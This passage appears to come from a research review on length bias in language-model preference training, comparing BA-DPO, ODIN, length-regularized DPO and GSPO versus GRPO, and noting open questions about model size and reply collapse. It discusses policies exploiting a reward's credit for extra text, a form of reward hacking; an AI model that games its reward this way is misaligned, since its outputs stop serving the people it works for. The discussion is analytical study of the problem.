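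The same work also shows that it is hard to say what counts as bias. Treating every win by the longer reply as bias gives a bias strength of 0.99. BA-DPO learns the strength during training, and it settled at about 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. Under these lower estimates, part of the preference for longer replies is not bias. We can't tell whether any of these estimates is right without an independent measure of how often the longer reply deserved to win.

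The role of model size is also unresolved once the reward and data are fixed. Shen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one meant to absorb the preference for length, on the assumption that small models learn simpler features. But the small model also had about three times the learning rate, so size was not the only difference. ODIN isolates length without a separate small model, using a second output on a single network.

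In BA-DPO's tests, length-regularized DPO reversed the bias by the same amount in models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's comparison of four reward models is still the best evidence that size matters, but it concerns the size of the reward model. No comparable experiment has changed only the size of the policy and measured reply length.

It is also unclear whether one explanation can cover both failures. A reward that gives too much or too little credit for extra text can produce either, and *ExpThink* moved a single model from useful reasoning to very short wrong answers by changing that credit. But GSPO shortened replies under the same reward that led GRPO to lengthen them. In the audio experiments of Yu and colleagues, replies collapsed even though the reward did not penalize reasoning, and no one has repeated that run with a different loss to find out why.
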